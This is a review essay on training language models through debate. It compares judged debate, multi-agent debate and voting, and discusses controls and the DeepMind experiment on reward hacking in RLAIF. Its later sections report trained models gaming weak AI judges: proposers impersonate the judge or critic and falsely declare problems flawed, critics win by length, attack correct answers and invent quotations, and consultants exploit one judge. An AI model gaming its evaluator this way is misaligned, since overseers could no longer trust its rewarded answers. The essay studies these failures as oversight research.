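An answer key removes the problem that judged debate is meant to solve, at least on the training questions. The reward is correct however persuasive a wrong answer is, and adding a weaker judge could only introduce mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that if such labels existed, "one would simply use them". They have in mind tasks that lack such labels, like summarising very long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values.

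The two research programmes therefore differ in more than the format of the debate:

| | Training on multi-agent debate | Training on judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | An answer key, a verifier trained on one, or the agents' own agreement | The judge's verdict |
| Relation between agents | Mostly cooperative | Opposed |
| Judge and debaters | Usually no separate judge | The judge is weaker than the debaters or has less information |
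| Success | Higher accuracy on a benchmark, for a team or one model | Accurate verdicts, and in the end more accurate or honest answers from the trained model |
| If the reward is wrong | The model learns its own shared mistakes, or learns to fool the verifier | The debaters learn to exploit the judge |

Some methods don't fit into one column. Park and colleagues' verifier in MAPoRL can be fooled, as a judge can, but it learned to grade from known answers to similar questions, which a judge of unanswerable questions couldn't do. MACA, the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, looks closer to the safety setting, but it has no outside judge. When the copies agree on a wrong answer, no copy is rewarded for arguing against it, whereas a debater who could show a judge the error would win by doing so.

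Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. If a judge misreads one solution in five at random, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. But if it tends to believe longer explanations, the model can earn more by writing at length, and further training makes this worse. A developer with an answer key would see accuracy fall and stop training, but a developer without one would see the reward keep rising and might have no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

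Most experiments on judged debate nevertheless use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure the result. Researchers keep the answers out of the debaters' reward and use them afterwards to count errors. The experiments therefore simulate the real problem, and success on school mathematics or reading comprehension may not carry over to questions without known answers.

### Earlier experiments measured the judge

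For several years, researchers mostly used the key to check the judge, not the trained model. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, an honest player and a player required to lie each named a digit, then took turns choosing the pixels. The judge then picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. The players chose their moves with a search procedure, so the experiment involved no trained debaters.

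In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters, copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

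The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and its confidence in a debater's side at the end was the debater's reward. During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, both for the same side. Arnesen and colleagues played the debate out from each speech to estimate its reward, r, then trained with a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of two responses is better. Theirs aims for a probability of preferring the first speech equal to

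σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

with γ set to 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. A larger difference in confidence gives a target closer to 1. The answer key doesn't appear anywhere in this reward.

The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version trained only to imitate example debates. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model than with the imitation-only version (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues note that the one earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight found no such improvement.

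They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Training made the consultants more persuasive too, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator did, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. Debaters who did well with the judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o. This was much less true of consultants, which suggests that they had learned to exploit one particular judge.

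The replies seem to have contributed little, even though refutation is supposed to be the main reason debate works. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 68% in consultancies. When it read two independent consultancies, one for each answer, it reached 75%. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from seeing a case for both sides. Accuracy was also the same whether each debater gave two speeches or only one, which left no room for replies.

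None of this shows whether the trained model answers questions better. The experiment assigned the answer the model had to defend, and both speeches in each training pair defended the same answer. The model practised defending right and wrong answers equally, so the training never taught it to prefer the right ones. Any change in its standalone accuracy would have been a side effect, and the published results don't include a measurement of it.

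Julian Michael, who worked on the study, described this gap in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael said the results so far showed that a supervisor could become more accurate, but the goal is to train more accurate models. Michael also pointed out a problem that appears only when models give their own answers. If both answers are wrong, the judge still has to pick a winner, and it isn't clear how to choose so that training moves the model in the right direction.

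### When debaters choose their own side

Consultancy with assigned answers is a pessimistic stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its responses. It is pessimistic because a model in ordinary training doesn't argue for a wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also looked at cases where a model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. They didn't train any models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine sets of questions, and models of equal or lower ability judged.

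When the answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Its advantage over asking the judge directly was much less consistent. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, though letting the judge read the text worked better. On tasks such as mathematics and science questions, where everyone had the same information, debate made GPT-3.5 a slightly better judge but made the weakest judge worse.

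When the model argued for its own answer without an opponent, the judge was about equally likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. An opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the reading tasks, the judge's overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than without one.

For training, though, overall accuracy is the wrong comparison. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, as Gemini was on the tasks without a hidden text. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers when the model has no opponent, but 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when it has one.

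| Invented example | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge's accuracy | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 90% | 90% | 77.2% | 0 |
| Opponent | 80% | 50% | 75.2% | 0.30 |

The judge is more accurate when there is no opponent, but only because most of the answers it accepts happen to be right. It doesn't reward the model more for a right answer than for a wrong one. Adding an opponent leads the judge to make more mistakes but still produces a useful training signal. A study that reports only the judge's accuracy could therefore rank two training methods in the wrong order.

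These results are limited evidence about free choice, because Kenton and colleagues selected the relevant cases from debates in which they had already assigned the sides, and the opponent always had to take the opposite view. In the 2018 proposal, both players may give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. Kenton and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

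### Human judges and weaker AI judges

If the reward comes from a judge, it matters who the judge is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people and several AI models judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides, and again nobody trained them. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

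Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Two facts make this contrast less clear. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, so about half of its gain could have come from people who lost confidence in a false belief and guessed. And with around a hundred people in each condition, the two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference.

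Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% when asked directly to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors but that fully automated training is a concern. Training runs need far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge is likely to be a model, perhaps one trained to predict human verdicts.

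Using a panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three identical models, supplied true or false beliefs in their prompts, and had them discuss a debate until they agreed. Discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judges were in effect holding their own multi-agent debate about the verdict, and they had the same problem with conformity as the agents described earlier. Discussion did improve accuracy by 6 points for panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

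### What each side can reply

Researchers who work on multi-agent debate never claimed to solve supervision. Estornell and colleagues set out to train two agents to collaborate, and a benchmark with known answers is a reasonable test of that. Known answers also make the experiment easier to interpret, because if a model trained on debates with a perfect reward doesn't improve, a faulty judge can't be the cause.

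Such results should worry safety researchers somewhat. A more accurate judge is useful only if training on its verdicts makes the model more accurate, and neither Arnesen and colleagues nor the studies of untrained debaters tested that. Judged debate could fail even with a good judge, for instance if training improves the model's arguments without changing its answers.

The small standalone gains from SDRL and MAPoRL don't settle whether judged debate improves a model's first answers. To improve alone under those methods, the model must learn something useful from reading the debate. When a judge reads the debate and its verdict sets the reward, the model's first answers can improve simply because the reward is more accurate. Testing this requires training a proposer on a weak judge's verdicts, then checking its proposals against an answer key that wasn't used to set the reward.

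## Is the gain more than voting, extra computation and ordinary training?

A team of debating models writes several times as many answers as a single model and usually votes on them at the end. A model trained on debates has also had more training than the model it started as. The extra answers, voting and training could explain every gain described so far, with the arguments themselves contributing little. Researchers have tested this explanation many times on models that weren't trained on debates, but much less often on models that were.

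### A vote with as many answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the GSM8K debate that Du and colleagues had published earlier that year. They kept the prompts, the three agents and the two rounds of discussion, and again used a version of GPT-3.5. But they tested it on all 1,319 problems instead of 100, and compared the debate with a vote over the same number of responses. A single response was correct 76.7% of the time.

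| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Du and colleagues had compared the finished debate with a vote over three responses. Debate still beats that vote here by half a point, but it loses to a vote over nine responses by 5.2 points, and the standard error on each score is only about one point. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a way of reaching consistency, similar to a vote that the models count themselves.

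They also found two other ways a comparison can make a method look better than it is. Some earlier work on self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer, had used the answer key to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, two rounds of review lowered the score to 74.7%, because the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Another study had reported a large gain from self-correction on a writing task, but its first prompt left out instructions that appeared later in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%. A weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from training in the same way, for instance if training mainly teaches the model an answer format that the untrained model's prompt never explained.

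### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of communication. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They used a vote over the first answers to measure the effect of having several agents, and any change after further rounds to measure the effect of letting them talk. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.0% alone, 76.9% by vote and 73.8% in the best of nine debate settings. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9% respectively. Debate scored lower than voting for both models, even though the best debates used fifteen responses per question and the vote used only five.

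For Qwen, though, the vote's higher average came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best debate setting scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that debate setting averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote's advantage was spread more widely, and it was ahead on most benchmarks.

To explain why talking adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as a set of imaginary votes. An agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to that answer's votes, then adds one vote for each answer it reads. They prove that under certain conditions the agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that each update leaves it unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues later extended this model for self-debate training.

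Suppose three agents face a yes-or-no question. Each holds five imaginary votes, three of them for the right answer, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then reads all three answers, including its own. On average 1.8 of them are right, so its expected belief afterwards is

(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6

If all three answers in a round happen by chance to be right, the belief rises to 0.75, and if all three happen to be wrong, it falls to 0.375. Averaged over all possible rounds, weighted by their probability, the belief stays the same.

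But the agents have now read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and that makes a vote less useful. Before the discussion, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. Afterwards it is right 64.2% of the time. The discussion brings the number of responses to six, while a vote over just five independent ones would have been right 68.3% of the time. (If each agent starts out right only 40% of the time, discussion helps the vote very slightly, from 35.2% to 35.8%.)

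The proof needs two conditions. First, the other agents must on average be as likely to be right as the agent reading them, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. Second, the agent must count answers without judging them, so that a sound argument moves it no more than a bad one. This second condition is an easily doubted claim about how language models behave. Choi and colleagues support it by showing that agents' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

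However, it can't be exactly right. The vote's 99% accuracy shows that Qwen's most common answer was correct on nearly every arithmetic problem. A discussion that neither helped nor hurt should have left the group between the single agent's 81% and the vote's 99%. After five rounds the group's accuracy was 67%, so the discussion probably did harm, through bad arguments or just longer prompts.

Choi and colleagues also deliberately broke the second condition. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for all later rounds. After five rounds, average accuracy reached 82.9%, six points above the vote. This version needs the answer key, so it only shows what debate could achieve if agents recognised correct answers. Two versions without the key, which nudged agents towards the majority's answer, improved on ordinary debate but reached at most about 76.3%, just below the vote.

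Training can supply some of what the answer key supplied there. Park and colleagues' untrained agents spoiled almost as many answers on GSM8K as they corrected, but after training they corrected far more than they spoiled. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) derives a similar effect without training the debaters to criticise. In its analysis, belief in the correct answer drifts upwards if agents attach confidence scores that track correctness, whereas more varied first answers only improve the starting point. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote. The two proofs are compatible because they start from different assumptions about how agents interpret one another's answers.

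The martingale argument explains why debate between models that haven't been trained to debate provides a weak training signal. It is consistent with a trained team doing better than a vote, so it isn't an objection to debate training. It gives no prediction about standalone accuracy, because a model that answers alone has no discussion to learn from.

### Equal budgets in 2026

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* extends the comparison that Huang and colleagues made on one model and one benchmark to 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy on 100 problems from each set.

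| Task | One answer | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds | Vote over 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points on tasks where there was room to improve. Compared with a vote over nine answers, it did equally well on three tasks and worse on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011). Even this comparison favoured debate, because the budget counted the answers agents wrote but not the ones they read from each other. With that reading included, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting.

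In the discussions in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate still didn't beat the vote, because adding six more independent answers raises accuracy about as much as those corrections do. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% before any exchange, rose to 87.2% after one, and stayed flat after that.

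*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) explains why debate usually doesn't beat voting. If an agent has a fixed number of tokens, reading an m-token message from each of n − 1 peers leaves (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Voting then does at least as well as debate unless the peers' messages let the agent solve problems that it couldn't solve alone with any amount of reasoning.

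In a vote over first answers, agents neither read each other's text nor revise their own answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested revision without the other agents' text. Ten copies of a model answered each question over three rounds, then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' responses before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, and in another condition it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems.

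| Model and task | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

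GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects from MMLU. In the top row, debate appears to add 33 points for Qwen over a single answer, but copies that never communicated gained 35, so a single-answer baseline can be very misleading. On MMLU-Hard, reading about other problems hurt Qwen's accuracy less than reading about the problem it was answering.

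These results slightly overstate the case against debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the most useful steps. All the MMLU-Hard results come from 100 questions, and the published error margins seem to be calculated as if three runs on those questions were 300 separate questions. Qwen's six-point deficit is probably real, but smaller differences in those rows may not be. For Llama, the difference between debate and self-correction isn't statistically significant on either task.

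Extra computation can also go into one long line of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single model with several kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. In the debate version, two agents answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a third model for a final answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8%. With 10,000, the scores were 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate did better only at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned.

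Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for this. Agents write their messages from the full context, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. This means a team can't beat a single model that makes perfect use of its context, but real models overlook things, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team can do better when that happens. In one test, they replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, and a team of agents working in sequence beat the single model.

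### Conditions under which debate does beat a vote

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions that a vote gets wrong even though at least one agent gave the right answer. A debate beats the vote if it corrects more of the vote's answers than it spoils. The corrections can come from this headroom or from questions that no agent got right at first.

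Suppose a majority vote is right on 700 of the 1,000 questions in an invented test. On 120 of the other 300, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on 180 no agent has it. If debate corrects 40% of the 120 and 5% of the 180 but changes 4% of the 700 right answers to wrong ones, the net gain is 48 + 9 − 28 = 29 questions, or 2.9 points. If it changes 9% of the 700 instead, it ends up six questions worse than the vote. Debate therefore needs agents that give right answers the majority missed and that can tell which of them is right.

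In Zhao and colleagues' test, four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% by debate, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. Most of that gap comes from one of the eight question sets, 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%, a difference of twelve questions. Without that set, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no gain from discussion. Their account of when debate should help is convincing, but these results are weak evidence that it often does.

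The other replies use teams of different models, which breaks the condition that an agent's peers are as likely to be right as it is and makes shared mistakes less common. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in other models' work. They prompted each debater to supply evidence that the other had missed, rather than to win or agree, and a judge model then decided. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B together scored 83.5, compared with 81.0 for the better of the two alone, and repeated sampling with a similar number of tokens didn't close the gap.

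They emphasise F2, which rewards finding errors more than it penalises false alarms. If 60% of the responses contained an error, a checker that flagged all of them would score 88. On F1, which weighs finding errors and avoiding false alarms more evenly, the pair beat the better single model by only 1.4 points in the one run with a reported F1 score. On GSM8K, the same kind of debate between two smaller models had no advantage over repeated sampling. On AIME 2024, the debate scored 20% and repeated sampling scored 13%, or six problems against four.

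Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, go further and say their result settles the question in debate's favour. They trained a small network to decide which of three models should read which earlier answers. Debate with this network scored 68.2% on hard MATH problems, 68.7% on the science test GPQA and 66.3% on MMLU-Pro. The best vote on each test scored 64.0%, 63.3% and 66.2%. Each test had 100 questions, and the vote on MMLU-Pro used about a fifth less computation than the debate, so a few more samples could easily have reversed the 0.2-point lead. When they replaced one of the three models with a newer version, debate without the trained network scored 62.2% on the MATH problems and a vote scored 62.5%.

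The network from Ye and colleagues had also learned from labelled questions (150 each for MATH and MMLU-Pro, and 98 for GPQA), while the voting baselines had no training. A fairer baseline would have used the same questions to learn how much weight to give each model's vote. The result may well hold up against that baseline, but for now it doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of labelled data. Most research on models trained with debates has the same problem.

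### What a fair training control would have to match

A control for training could be modelled on the self-correction condition in *The Cost of Consensus*. Two copies of a model would train on the same questions and labels, using the same algorithm and the same number of sampled responses and updates, but only one copy would receive other agents' text. Each would then answer new questions alone, once per question.

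Each missing match leaves a different explanation open:

| If this differs | The gain could come from | Systems that matched it, at least roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Practice on that kind of problem | SDRL; the runs without a partner by Lin and colleagues |
| Labels | More accurate labels | SDRL, which used one answer key throughout |
| Number of responses | More chances to solve hard problems | SDRL's shorter run |
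| Algorithm and updates | A better or longer training procedure | MACA's test of its training prompt |
| Source of the responses | Copying a stronger model | SDRL and MACA, which used copies of the student |

ACC-Collab's fine-tuning baseline had no rejected responses to learn from, so it didn't match the training algorithm used on the debate data. AgentArk didn't train a student on solutions the large teacher produced without debate. Either missing run would have taken less computation than the debates.

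Other agents' text can enter training in two places, and a good control would test them separately. It may affect the label, as when a debate decides which answer counts as correct. That debate should be compared with a vote over the same number of responses. MACA's debates produced better training data than its votes, but the debates used six responses and the votes used three. The text may also appear in the prompt that the model trains on. MACA tested removing it from the prompt and found no clear effect on first answers. This is the closest any of these systems came to isolating the effect of the text itself.

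For a method with debate turns, such as SDRL, one control isn't enough. SDRL asks the model for a second answer to some problems after showing it two earlier solutions. A full experiment would have four versions of that second attempt, all with the same rewards and the same number of responses:

- the question alone
- the question with the model's own earlier solution
- the question, that solution and another agent's work on an unrelated problem
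- the question, that solution and another agent's solution to the same problem

If the bottom version did no better than the question alone, the gain would come from extra practice on those problems. If it did no better than the version with the model's own solution, the gain would come from practice at revising. If the unrelated text worked just as well, the gain would come from the longer prompt rather than the argument. SDRL's control had no second attempts, so the 1.3 to 1.5 points that Liu and colleagues gained with frequency pairs could come from any of these three causes.

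Gains that small are also hard to measure. If accuracy is near 50% and the two models' errors are independent, each model must answer almost 9,000 questions before a difference of 1.5 points reaches two standard errors. Testing both models on the same questions reduces that number, and asking each question several times helps somewhat. Neither method measures how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. Measuring that requires several training runs of each version, and most of the work described here reports only one.

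No trained system was compared with a baseline that matched it on voting, computation and ordinary training all at once. Still, the partial controls for SDRL, and for MAPoRL as Lin and colleagues ran it, suggest that ordinary training accounts for much of the gain when the model answers alone. The exception is MACA's comparison of debate with a vote, and the obvious next experiment is to repeat it with a vote over six responses.

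### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters answering school mathematics or multiple-choice questions. Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often check and correct their own reasoning as they write. This could make debate redundant, or it could make debate more useful, because a model that checks reasoning well might also recognise a good argument from another model.

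In the tests so far, the results for models without long reasoning change little with size. Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the model scored 75.7% alone, 94.3% with voting and 94.0% in the best debate. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 87.1% alone, so the larger model probably lost marks for answers that the grading program couldn't read, a problem that voting fixes as well as debate does.

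The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Tran and Kiela. On MuSiQue, the harder of their two datasets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 40.7% alone and 31.5% in debate with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, and 41.7% alone and 36.0% in debate with a limit of 10,000. This model apparently does better with one long chain of thought than with the same token limit divided between debaters.

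With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, debate led on MuSiQue at every thinking limit from 500 tokens upwards, and scored 45.8% against the single model's 42.8% at 10,000. But a single Gemini call showed far less thinking than the limit allowed, and a debate makes several calls, so the debaters probably did more thinking in total. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single model to analyse the question at more length, it reached 43.6%. They consider the remaining difference too small to distinguish from chance.

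Long reasoning can also distort measurements of debate in either direction. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, five reasoning models produced so much text that their debates overflowed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In a comparison across the whole pool, debate at first seemed to lose to voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points. A training run that scored such empty answers as failures would teach the model about prompt length rather than debate.

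Evidence on newer models is indirect. Qian ran debates on opinion questions among models from the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 generations, and agents ended with the option they started with in 92 to 97% of comparisons. If they changed their answers as rarely on questions with a right answer, debate could correct or spoil few answers, and a final vote would be close to a vote over first answers. But opinion questions give an agent little reason to change its answer, so agents might switch more often in mathematics or science.

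None of these studies ran the full training control on a large reasoning model. The nearest result is from MADA-RL, where a small reasoning model trained without debate improved only slightly at answering alone. A large model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has probably gained most of what ordinary training can give it on school mathematics. Any further gain from debate would have to appear on harder problems, which the model sometimes but not usually gets right.

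## Does standalone accuracy still rise when a weak judge replaces the answer key?

The sceptics' alternative to debate is ordinary training on known answers, which requires an answer key. Without a key, the natural baseline is to train a model on a weak judge's verdicts with no opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on such verdicts in 2024, but they assigned the debaters' answers and measured the judge's accuracy. In 2026, two groups let the model give its own answer, rewarded it according to the judge's verdict, and used an answer key only to measure accuracy. Standalone accuracy rose in both experiments, but both used mathematics problems, and both critics learned to bluff.

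### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's judgment supplies the reward. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic. The proposer reads a math problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. Both reason in private before writing.

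The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stay frozen. It receives the problem, the solution and the critique, and judges whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times for each debate. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

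The problems come from a private collection similar to AIME, split evenly between training and validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it.

Accuracy here means the share of validation problems on which the proposer's first solution ends in the known correct answer. The proposer writes that solution before any critique, and no vote or revision follows, so the score is S₁, the trained model's standalone accuracy. Kenton and colleagues intend to use only this first response when the model is deployed.

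The experiment compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge saw the proposer's solution without a critique. The other was ordinary RLVR, in which the answer key supplied the reward, and it gave an approximate ceiling for debate.

### Reward hacking without an opponent

In the baseline, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The proposer had learned to win verdicts without giving correct answers. It wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, declared some problems flawed, and inserted commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

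Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. They didn't rely on the judge's accuracy because it can be high even when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, for example, a judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate.

| Invented example | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
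|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only 12 points, but a right answer now earns less than 0.09 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.60.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, the reward rose more slowly, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the impersonation.

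### What "45% of the gap" means

The 45% figure compares the peak validation accuracies:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63 | 71.74 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74 | 73.69 |
| Answer key | 77.30 | 75.85 |

Training on true answers beat the baseline, which used the judge alone, by 4.67 points. Debate, which adds a critic, beat it by 2.11. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key (2.11 / 4.67). That figure is neither the rise in accuracy nor debate's share of the key's full benefit, because training with the judge alone also improved the model. The model started just below 66.7% and gained at least 5.9 points with the judge alone, 8.0 with debate and 10.6 with the key. Relative to that starting point, debate delivered roughly three quarters of the key's benefit.

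The 45% is also imprecise. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs but had only one run with the answer key, so another such run could easily change the ceiling.

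Comparing peak accuracy also makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. Training too long would lose much of the baseline's gain but keep most of the gain from debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point difference, and it probably is for questions without an answer key.

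The proposer's slower training complicates the comparison with the baseline. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to fool a judge. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the debaters seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and the proposer's behaviour late in training was different in kind. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

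### Keeping the critic from fooling the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think players in debate training will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

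Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it lost reward when it agreed with the proposer, and it learned to attack correct solutions anyway. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real, and these seldom won a majority of the verdicts.

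Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline was hacked sooner. Debate with a critique held up better, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference. So an extra round can partly make up for a weaker judge. The arguments got worse, though, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the proposer answering in capital letters.

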